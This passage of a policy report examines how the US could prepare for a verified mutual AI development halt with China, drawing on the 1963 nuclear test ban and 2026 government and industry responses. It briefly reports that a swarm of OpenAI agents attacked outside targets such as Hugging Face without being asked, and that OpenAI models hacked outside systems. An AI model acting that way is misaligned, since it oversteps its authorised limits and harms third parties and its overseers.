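IFP believes that all 23 of its recommendations meet these criteria, but they are not equally convincing on the third. The last column below is a judgement of how valuable each group of recommendations would be to a security official if America and China never agreed on anything.

| Area | Main recommendations | Value without a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (2) | Companies publish data on automated research; Congress requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers | Moderate |
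| Government capacity (3) | More money for CAISI, clearer roles for agencies, better intelligence on Chinese AI | High |
| Risk strategy (1) | CAISI writes guidelines with thresholds | Moderate |
| Verification (6) | A consortium, test hardware, prizes, a verifiable data centre, research programmes, monitoring of foreign compute | Low, except for the monitoring |
| Resilience (2) | Stronger cyber and biological defences | High |
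| Extending the US lead (7) | Controls on chips and equipment, action on distillation, a chip registry, model security, electricity, data centres | High |
| International work (2) | Guidelines and verification talks with China and with other countries | Low to moderate |

Seven of the recommendations are about lengthening America's lead and only two are about diplomacy, which suggests IFP is trying to persuade people who want to preserve that lead.

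The verification proposals are the ones most specific to a future agreement. The main one is an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, which would decide what governments need to be able to check and would fund the technology for checking it. IFP counts barely 50 people working on this worldwide. One proposal is a contest in which teams each get a small cluster of chips and sign mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. The consortium would also build a pilot data centre where an outsider could confirm what the chips were doing, and American intelligence agencies would try to defeat those checks.

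Most of this would have limited value if no agreement ever came, though IFP suggests a few other uses, such as letting companies prove to each other that they haven't trained on dangerous virology data. But the sums are small by the industry's standards, so a sceptical official could treat the spending as cheap insurance. A single rack of advanced AI servers can cost over $3 million, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions.

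Monitoring foreign compute is much easier to justify. IFP wants intelligence agencies to use satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, human sources and chip sales records to find out where rivals keep large numbers of chips and what they use them for. America can do this without China's permission. It would help catch smugglers now, and if a president needed a rough agreement with China quickly, it would probably provide most of the evidence that China was complying.

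The chip registry also has two uses. Knowing who bought American chips would help the Commerce Department enforce export controls, and the same list would be the starting point for a mutual halt. The Chip Security Act, which IFP supports, would require chips to verify their location. Security officials who support that law to stop smuggling would also be helping to build the capacity for a halt.

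Model security may be the strongest item. IFP says that well-resourced state-backed spies can currently steal the weights of American models. A theft could wipe out America's lead at once. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small proof-of-concept data centre that could resist such theft, and $277–345 million for a larger one. America would want that protection in a race, and even more during a halt, when stealing a model might be the quickest way for China to cheat.

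But the package's verification and security measures interfere with each other. IFP admits in a footnote that some verification equipment could give spies and untrustworthy insiders new ways into a highly secure data centre. It therefore proposes separate pilot sites for verification and security. Separate sites are sensible for a research programme, but in a real halt inspectors would most want to check the sites with the best-protected models.

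### How much the lead could grow

IFP expects a longer lead to let America proceed more cautiously. It estimates that America has about ten times China's compute and is about eight months ahead. America and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much compute as China, but lose most of that advantage through approved sales, smuggling, production by foreign chip factories for Chinese front companies, and cloud rental. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot used a cloud service to train Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

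IFP estimates that tighter controls could raise America's compute advantage over China to well over 100-fold and add several months to its lead. Stopping distillation could add about seven more months. In the best case, America would be more than two years ahead.

That would make a pause much less risky. If China kept working at full pace, a six-month pause would cut an eight-month US lead to two months, but a two-year lead only to 18 months. An official counting on a two-year lead could tolerate a fair amount of Chinese cheating.

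However, the best case looks optimistic. Eight months plus seven is 15, so chip controls and better security would have to add at least nine more. The distillation figure comes from an estimate by the American industry, which wants the government's help against distillation. A lead of 12 to 18 months seems safer to plan for, and even that assumes Washington enforces its controls better than it has so far.

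### Concessions, and talks as a delaying tactic

China might ask for looser chip controls in return for joining a halt. By agreeing, America would give up the advantage that makes a halt tolerable for it. If the halt collapsed after a year, China would still have the chips.

Washington is already making this concession without getting any restraint in return. In the post quoted by CyberScoop, Padilla points out that the bureau that stopped Fable and Mythos readily lets companies sell advanced AI chips to China, provided the government gets a share of the revenue. An official who would refuse to trade chips for a verified halt has even more reason to object to selling them for money. If America did offer chips for a halt, it could require that they stay in monitored data centres, so that China would lose access if it broke the agreement.

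There is less reason to fear that Beijing would use talks to catch up, because talking doesn't slow American companies down. China would gain time only if Washington also held something back. IFP proposes a modest agenda in which the two governments would compare guidelines for managing automated research and discuss which verification technologies they might use. American and Chinese companies had already signed a common set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

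Washington could still hold back on export controls to keep the talks friendly. So far the AI dialogue doesn't seem to have had that effect. In November 2026, while Bessent was still presenting the dialogue, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in its chip controls, according to Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Lutnick was earlier reluctant to tighten controls because he feared a trade war, and that fear would exist even without talks about AI.

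### The same measures seen from Beijing

IFP thinks a longer lead would give America more leverage in negotiations, and Amodei likewise combines limits on dangerous models with stricter controls on chips for China. This approach is politically appealing in America because an official can support the whole package without trusting Beijing.

It could also make a mutual halt harder to get. When lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). A halt would freeze each country roughly where it stood, so a longer American lead would leave China in a worse position. In the model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues described earlier, a country well behind had to fear losing control about seven times as much as the leader did before it would join a mutual pause.

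Leverage works only if Washington is willing to give something up for an agreement, and the obvious offer is to relax the controls. Yet many of the officials IFP hopes to win over want those controls for their own sake and would see relaxing them as giving up an advantage. The restrictions that make readiness acceptable to these officials are the ones a Chinese negotiator would most want removed before signing.

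## What nuclear testing shows about restraint and readiness

The United States has previously negotiated a halt with a rival it distrusted. In 1958 it joined the Soviet Union and Britain in a moratorium on nuclear tests, without agreed inspection, which collapsed after 34 months. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 lasted much longer, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers in the American armed forces, supported it. The Chiefs wanted to be sure that America was ready to resume testing, while advocates of halt readiness for AI mostly talk about being ready to stop.

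### The moratorium of 1958–61

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, trace the moratorium on nuclear testing to public fear of radioactive fallout. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it was stopping its tests, which put pressure on Washington to follow. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to verify a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban.

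Nobody built the monitoring network. Instruments could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In 1960 they asked for about 20 visits a year, and the Soviets offered three. The American case rested partly on Air Force analysts' overestimate of how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. Their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

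The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the inspectors would be spies. He had some reason to, since Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into a closed country. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

The moratorium's terms also became vaguer. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but he did not resume it. In January 1960 Khrushchev promised not to test unless Western nations did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. France tested its first bomb the next month. By 1961 neither superpower had a clear obligation to continue the halt, and they had never agreed on what would end it.

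### Who was ready in September 1961

The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb the next day. It carried out 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them larger than a megaton, according to the foreword to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official history by a scientist who helped run the American tests. The Soviet Union must have prepared for a series this large while its diplomats were still negotiating.

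The United States had meanwhile dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific. In January 1960 the Defense Department decided it was no longer worth keeping the Pacific site able to resume testing within 12 months. The foreword to Ogle's history calls the American return to testing "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly".

America resumed underground tests within about two weeks. President Kennedy had wanted the first explosion to be bigger than the first Soviet one, but it yielded only 2.6 kilotons. Atmospheric tests did not resume until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. Time described a force of 12,000 men, 100 planes and 40 ships, and quoted Ogle as saying that his team was cutting corners on organisation, but not on safety. Some of the delay was political, since Kennedy worried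 about opinion at the United Nations and was still seeking a treaty that April, so a more willing president could probably have started sooner.

American sensors detected the first Soviet explosion almost immediately, but Washington had no warning of the preparations. Kennedy said that being fooled once was the Soviets' fault, but being fooled twice would be America's. He wanted any future agreement to include inspection for test preparations as well as tests, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*. In a letter listed in the State Department's *October 1961*, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, opposed another uncontrolled moratorium.

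The episode supports officials' fear that a rival would use an AI pause to prepare. But the damage to America was limited. According to Burr and Montford, American and British experts still thought in December 1961 that the United States had the overall nuclear advantage, though they feared the Soviets could overtake it in two or three years if America didn't test in the atmosphere. America had lost time but still had the laboratories, money and scientists to recover.

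### A ban the Chiefs could accept

Kennedy first tried for a comprehensive ban, which would have covered underground tests too. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten inspections a year, and Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five. The Soviets would accept only two or three. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the American draft anyway, because the Soviets could make significant progress with tests too small to detect while the United States obeyed the ban.

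The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect with its own instruments. The State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) records that the Chiefs had already accepted that such a ban would not need on-site inspection. American, British and Soviet negotiators then settled the text in Moscow within days.

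The Chiefs were still wary. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, asked the Secretary of State why the Russians wanted a treaty now, having rejected similar offers since 1959 (Taylor (1963), *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*). On 12 August the Chiefs concluded that the treaty's advantages outweighed its drawbacks. They thought it could help stabilise international politics and widen the split between Moscow and Beijing. But they feared that "euphoria" would make Americans less vigilant, and they believed the Soviets were ahead in very large weapons.

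Taylor took the Chiefs' conditions to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 August. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a report for Congress, reproduces the four "safeguards" on which their support depended:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly
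- better ways to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's advisers, later said that the Chiefs had charged a "high price". Kennedy accepted their terms. In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 10 September, he promised to continue underground testing and said that America could resume atmospheric tests "forthwith" if the Soviets broke the treaty. The letter helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and on 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

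The treaty also allowed a country to withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject threatened its supreme interests. The White House considered this clause essential to winning the Senate's support. Washington had Chinese tests particularly in mind, but the United States stayed in the treaty when China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

### What the safeguards cost

In October 1963 Seaborg told Congress that his commission expected to spend $121 million over 20 months on readiness to resume atmospheric tests, then $20–25 million a year to maintain it. The money would pay for instruments, rockets, specially equipped aircraft and construction in the Pacific. The Pentagon would spend another $42 million on construction at Johnston Island, mostly to enlarge the island. These figures are in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation,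 Fiscal Year 1964* (1963).

The aim was to be able to test an existing weapon within two months of a decision, a new design within three, and a weapon's effects within six. Not all of these capabilities existed when the Senate voted. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had said it would take about another year to be ready for the effects tests, so the senators had to rely partly on a promise.

The other safeguards cost money too. The commission's budget for underground tests in the 1964 financial year rose from $88.0 million to $130.6 million. The commission also requested nearly $18 million for 12 construction projects, including a larger cafeteria at the Livermore weapons laboratory. A general explained that the government was upgrading the laboratories to show staff that "weapons work is still important to this country". Representative Craig Hosmer thought the full programme would cost about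 $1 billion to set up and $250 million a year to maintain.

In 1964 the US government planned a rehearsal near Johnston Island with planes and unloaded weapons, according to *Nuclear Tests* (1964) in the New Zealand newspaper the Press. Enthusiasm faded as underground testing proved useful. In 1976 President Ford reduced the requirement to a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress banned spending on it. Burr and Montford cite a total cost of $1.6–3 billion for a capability the US never used.

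Medalia notes that the safeguards lacked detailed measures of success, so people disagreed about whether governments had kept their promises. The amount a government has spent doesn't show how quickly it could act. An official who accepted an AI halt in return for readiness to resume would therefore have good reason to ask for regular drills with a deadline.

### Why the bargain worked in 1963

Readiness to resume made the treaty easier for the military to support, but it was only one part of the bargain. Each side could check the ban from outside the other's territory and could keep improving its weapons through underground tests. Many American officials also thought the treaty would protect America's lead. McNamara told the West German chancellor that it would leave America with atomic technology that the Soviets could never obtain.

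The Senate's 1999 vote on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty helps separate these reasons. The treaty would have banned all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. President Clinton had attached six safeguards, including the ability to resume testing, and the Joint Chiefs supported the package. Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, said, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." The Senate accepted the safeguards by unanimous consent and then rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

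Party politics had changed since 1963, so the comparison is imperfect. But the main arguments in 1999 were about whether America could detect small secret tests and keep its weapons reliable without testing. Safeguards and military support did not settle either question.

### A readiness-to-resume clause for AI

An AI agreement could copy the four safeguards of 1963. The counterparts below are illustrative.

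| 1963 safeguard | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Underground tests continue | Companies keep selling existing models and can still train smaller ones |
| Laboratories keep their scientists | Research teams stay together and work on safety, testing and applications |
| Equipment stands ready for atmospheric tests | Chips stay in working order, with the fast cables for large training runs in sealed storage nearby |
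| Detection improves | Intelligence agencies watch Chinese data centres, chips and researchers more closely |

The main benefit would be to limit what America lost if China cheated. Extending the earlier arithmetic gives

lead left = lead before − Chinese pace × (months to notice + months to restart)

Suppose America starts six months ahead and China resumes at full pace. If America needs one month to notice and two to restart, it keeps a three-month lead. If restarting takes eight months, about as long as the return to atmospheric testing took, America ends up three months behind. Quick detection matters just as much. If America can restart in two months but takes four to notice, it loses its whole lead.

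As in the earlier model, the less America would lose by halting alone, the less assurance it needs that China would halt too. Readiness to resume reduces that loss, so it could persuade an official who favors a mutual halt but doubts that China would comply.

The 1963 test ban treaty required only three months' notice to withdraw and let each country keep its test equipment. MIRI's draft AI treaty would require 12 months' notice and leave a withdrawing country with no large clusters. A US security official would probably prefer the 1963 terms, but they would apply to China too, so both countries could quickly return to racing.

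A short restart time could also pressure a president to decide quickly. Before the Soviets resumed testing, people at Livermore wanted America to be able to resume sooner, partly so that officials couldn't use a long lead time as an excuse for delay. In an AI crisis, some delay might give diplomats time to find out whether a suspicious training run was a breach.

Keeping the chips and researchers ready would get harder over time. After a halt of several years, the stored chips would be out of date unless both countries kept making new ones. Researchers might also lose skills they were no longer allowed to practise. The United States stopped all nuclear testing in 1992, and in 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates warned of a "serious brain drain" among its weapons designers and technicians. The Joint Chiefs had less to worry about in 1963 because weapons designers could keep testing underground.

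The 1999 safeguards offer a useful model for exit terms. Each year the Secretaries of Defense and Energy would have had to certify that America's nuclear weapons were safe and reliable. If they couldn't, and the president decided testing was necessary, he would have consulted the Senate and withdrawn from the treaty. An AI version could require intelligence chiefs to certify China's compliance, probably every month, since America could lose its whole lead in a year. Medalia also suggests that a president who wanted to leave a test ban should have to ask Congress to approve specific tests at the same time. An AI law could similarly require the president to name the training run America needed, which would discourage withdrawing only for show.

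### Where the comparison is weakest

Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, but a forbidden training run is much harder to tell from permitted work without inspectors on site. In this respect, an AI halt looks more like the comprehensive test ban that the Joint Chiefs rejected than the limited one they accepted. Small hidden clusters and better algorithms would pose the same problem as small underground tests, and officials could argue for years about how many inspections were enough.

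The 1963 ban was also easy to accept because it left so much weapons work legal. Underground tests became routine, and in 1971 a Pentagon official credited testing since 1963 with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles much more effective. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, but it ended American and Soviet fallout, so The New York Review of Books (1970) was too harsh in calling it the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion".

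The Institute for Progress's version of pacing is closer to this bargain than MIRI's treaty is, because it would let most AI work continue, which would probably make it easier for officials to support. But if the permitted work could itself lead to an AI system that nobody could control, the agreement would fail at its main purpose even while keeping the military's support. Moving nuclear tests underground, by contrast, largely dealt with fallout.

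Governments also ran the nuclear tests, whereas private companies build frontier AI. Congress could keep Johnston Island ready for testing for $20–25 million a year plus the Pentagon's share. A single cluster of 100,000 H100 chips cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, and its owner would want it to earn money during a halt. Kennedy could promise to keep the weapons laboratories strong because Washington paid for them. A president who promised to keep the teams at OpenAI and Anthropic together would need the companies to agree, and the researchers could still resign.

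## How Washington responded to the 2026 proposals

In the second half of 2026, American officials had to respond to requests to slow frontier AI. Employees of the leading companies asked for help with pacing in July, several chief executives called for a slowdown in September, and President Trump answered them publicly. These proposals were looser than a halt-readiness plan with a trigger and inspectors, so the responses are only indirect evidence of how officials would receive such a plan.

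### Voluntary testing in August

After *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the labs were looking for neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time. Axios described a large financial obstacle in addition to the usual fear of ceding ground to China, because roughly 40% of the stock market depended on investors' expectations about AI. A mutual halt would address the fear of losing ground to China but would leave the financial risk in place.

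On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev 2026) describes the framework under discussion. Companies can give the government an advanced model to test up to 30 days before release, and the government protects their intellectual property in return. The framework also has a classified threshold, which presumably determines which models it covers.

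Officials were carrying out an executive order issued on 2 June, eight weeks before the employees' statement, so they were probably not replying to it. They were also dealing with finished models, whereas the employees wanted tools for pacing the research that produces them. The 30-day window does match the one in Demis Hassabis's July plan.

A secret threshold may make sense for domestic testing, since publishing it would show attackers which capabilities the government worries about most. But it would not work as the trigger for a mutual halt, because China could hardly agree to a threshold it couldn't see.

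### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for much more, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

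He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. They can learn far more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is also a good argument for halt readiness, since a government would want to be able to call a halt at the right moment if its value depends so much on timing.

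His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
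3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including China.

Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order, and that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. But an official worried about China would scrutinize the second step, because it could slow American companies before Beijing had agreed to anything. Amodei would keep export controls in place to protect the lead, so his answer depends on how well Washington enforces them.

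For the third step, he described four levels of agreement, which Huamani and Chan (2026) list from easiest to hardest in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The last column below is a judgement of what each level would contribute to a mutual halt.

| Level | What governments would agree | Contribution to a mutual halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow bans | To ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons | Practice in negotiating, and little else |
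| 2. Testing before release | To test models for cyber and biological risks, possibly through a global standards body | Shared measurements, which a trigger would need |
| 3. Speed limit | To cap how fast AI systems can develop improved versions of themselves | Ways to check research inside the labs |
| 4. Full pacing, or even a pause | To limit the overall rate of AI development substantially | A halt, or something close to one |

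Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting model training, so even his plan includes a mutual halt only in the most extreme form of its hardest level. But the lower levels could supply some of the tools for a halt. Two governments that had spent a year comparing test results would find it much easier to agree on what should trigger one than two that had never compared results.

Sam Altman of OpenAI took a similar position. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He expected AI progress to remain rapid under pacing, though slower than it could be, and thought the benefits would justify the slowdown. He also said "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but didn't think OpenAI had to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting.

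### What a speed limit would cost America

Huamani and Chan quote Amodei's main argument for the third level, that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent.

Whether he is right depends on what China does in the meantime. The earlier arithmetic can be extended to cover a slowdown as well as a complete stop:

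lead after = lead before + (American pace − Chinese pace) × months

A pace of 1 is the speed at which American labs advanced before AI took over much of the research, and the lead is measured in months of progress at that speed. Suppose America starts six months ahead, automated research raises a country's pace to 4, and a speed limit would hold it to 2. These numbers are only illustrative. After six months, the results would be:

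| Situation | American pace | Chinese pace | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, only America has automated its research | 4 | 1 | 24 months |
| Limit on America, only America has automated | 2 | 1 | 12 months |
| No limit, both have automated | 4 | 4 | 6 months |
| Limit on America alone, both have automated | 2 | 4 | 6 months behind |
| Limit on both, both have automated | 2 | 2 | 6 months |

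Amodei proposed this level as an agreement between governments, and he is right that America would keep its lead under a limit that binds both countries. America would also get more warning, because China would take three months to reach America's present level instead of a month and a half. A limit on America alone would be tolerable as long as Chinese labs hadn't automated their research, but disastrous if they had.

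Some officials would still object to the second row. If they hope that self-improving AI will put America permanently out of reach, then settling for 12 months instead of 24 gives up the advantage they want. Binding China doesn't help, because in that row China isn't moving fast enough for the limit to affect it.

The comparison with missiles is weaker on verification, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show how quickly a lab's models are improving. The companies also haven't settled what a "paced" lab would look like. In the Carnegie Endowment discussion *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht asks whether the standard should concern what models can do, how a company allocates its compute, or how it divides resources between serving customers and developing new systems. Inspectors would need different evidence for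 each.

### Trump's reply

Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown within a day or two. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

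In a Truth Social post the next morning, Trump elaborated that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*). He said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and that his administration had stopped people like Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things. He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China". CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he said the United States had to keep its lead over China.

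Trump objected that a slowdown would help China, a concern that a mutual halt could address. He also argued that AI needs no new guardrails because he can already deal with any danger, and binding China to a halt would not address that objection.

Trump's claim to have enough power is partly right, as the June order against Anthropic showed. But power over American companies doesn't let a president find out where China's chips are or what they are computing. A guardrail that consists of one president also disappears when he leaves office, which for Trump is in January 2029. Beijing would have little reason to rely on it even before then.

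A White House that opposes pacing could also prevent companies from arranging it themselves. Competitors who agree to limit their products risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to grant waivers. Leicht notes that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. He adds that some frontier developers had not joined the others, and that a single major defector could leave almost as much risk as before.

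Some people oppose the waivers for reasons other than China. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful labs in one country would set the limits for everyone. He said a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Michael Kratsios gave a similar warning about entrenched incumbents, but he was arguing against safety rules, while Gomez was arguing about who should write them.

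### Congress and former security officials

Members of Congress showed more interest in restraint than the president did. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, told Huamani and Chan that senators from both parties had begun to advance different forms of oversight within days. Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. A senator can also want companies to report incidents or test their models without accepting that the government should be able to stop frontier development.

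Two people who used to work on security in government also commented that week. One of them, Connor Martin, was deputy director for the Treasury's Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign deals for threats to national security. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he takes the danger seriously. He cites Anthropic's report that users had tried to get its model's help with research that could contribute to biological weapons, and says officials worried about this kind of misuse when he was in government.

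Martin thinks an indefinite pause is "not practical" because people in the industry believe that someone will eventually build any technology that is possible. He has more hope for pacing, which might add "just enough drag" to get safeguards right. His argument is against stopping forever, and it is much weaker against a halt with a fixed length and a specific purpose. But it doesn't depend on America stopping alone, so a promise to bind China wouldn't be enough to change his mind about an indefinite pause.

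He says Anthropic and OpenAI see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. But if each only wants assurance that the other won't take advantage, their position is closer to an assurance game, and embedded evaluators could remove much of the problem by confirming that both had slowed down.

Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested a different measure of success. People expect planes to arrive on time without crashing, he said, but they tolerate significant failures in AI. He also thought treating the competition as an arms race creates an "existential adversary", which makes cooperation harder.

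Both men have left government, so they can speak more freely than an official who would be blamed for losing America's lead. Their comments show that people with security backgrounds can be open to restraint, but not how common that is among current officials. To find out, a survey would need separate questions about a unilateral pause, a verified mutual halt, and readiness for such a halt, because an official could easily reject the first and accept the other two. A war game could test whether players who approve of a halt in principle would still order one when they suspected China of cheating.

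Serving officials also have a practical interest in the answer. Scott Singer, in the same Carnegie discussion as Leicht, notes that American AI companies have become central to the government's national security work, despite Anthropic's public fight with the Pentagon. A halt would delay the next version of these models for agencies that rely on them. But these agencies probably also see the models fail more often than the public does.

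### Where the think tanks saw the obstacles

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, came out two days before Amodei's essay. It recommended that the two governments explore pacing at their September AI dialogue, and suggested starting with a way to define urgent safety concerns and with shared AI research. Defining those concerns is one of the more useful ideas for halt readiness, because the two countries can't agree on a trigger until they agree on what would count as an emergency. Officials who are afraid of falling behind would also give up very little by agreeing to it, since defining a danger slows nobody down. Sharing research is more delicate, because some safety research also makes models more capable.

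The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was noncommittal about whether the two leaders would act. Its full title adds that readers shouldn't count them out either. Fear of catastrophe had at least put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting.

Leicht, at Carnegie, gave the clearest account of the steps. The industry would first agree on a standard for pacing, then on how to check that companies were meeting it. The government would then have to decide that pacing was desirable, remove the legal barriers, turn the industry's consensus into rules so that nobody could defect, and eventually take the approach to other countries. He saw the government as the main difficulty, because Trump had shown no interest.

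Leicht's sequence is natural for a regulator but awkward for a security official, who would have to support binding rules on American companies before knowing what China would do. Congress could reduce this problem by making the strictest rules conditional on China adopting matching limits, and it could do the same with a power to halt.

Singer was more concerned with verification. He said the science was at an early stage and it wasn't yet clear what was technically possible or what would be most useful, but he still thought governments and companies should invest in it. He also thought Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflected current politics more than a permanent position.

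Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave more weight to the financial stakes. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman had said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. AI shares fell after the calls for a slowdown. Spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a decision that hurt these companies would probably affect the whole economy. The Treasury would have to worry about that even if China stopped on the same day, and a mutual halt might hurt America more than China, because American investors have invested more in frontier AI.

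The analysts therefore disagreed about what to fix first. If Martin is right, investors would still strongly oppose a halt even after an agreement with China. Leicht's view implies that even full agreement among companies would not be enough without a different attitude in the White House. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, was more pessimistic than either. She told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory, but that the coordination it would need was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested making companies more responsible for the risks of their technology and limiting data centres' access to electricity and water. Governments could do both without other countries' cooperation, but restricting electricity only in America would create the kind of handicap that security officials fear.

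### What the administration accepted

On 29 September, two weeks after Trump dismissed guardrails, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI came to the White House at his invitation and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

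Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A mutual halt would answer the worry about China that Vance raised in 2025, but it would require the government to give these companies orders, which he would rather avoid.

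The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the document "a start". It mentions possible future laws or regulations, so a later administration, or this one after a serious accident, could build on it without repudiating it.

The White House set deadlines on 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, while minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before those standards are settled.

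Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had identified a related weakness in September. She said independent auditing would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" measure until companies fix their commitments and publish them. A New York Times report published on the afternoon of the signing, which Basu recounts, supported her point. It said OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team can't help if executives don't listen to it, and outside auditing would have the same problem unless someone could act on the findings.

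The Accord could still support halt readiness, because auditors who know how a frontier company uses its compute could help confirm that it had obeyed a halt. Beijing would give their findings less weight, and would want evidence from people American companies hadn't hired. Washington would have the same doubts about auditors chosen by Chinese companies.

The White House seems willing to accept measures that leave China out, as long as the burden on American companies is small. Neither the Accord nor the August testing framework binds any Chinese company, and officials accepted both because neither requires American companies to slow down very much.

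### Amodei against a pause

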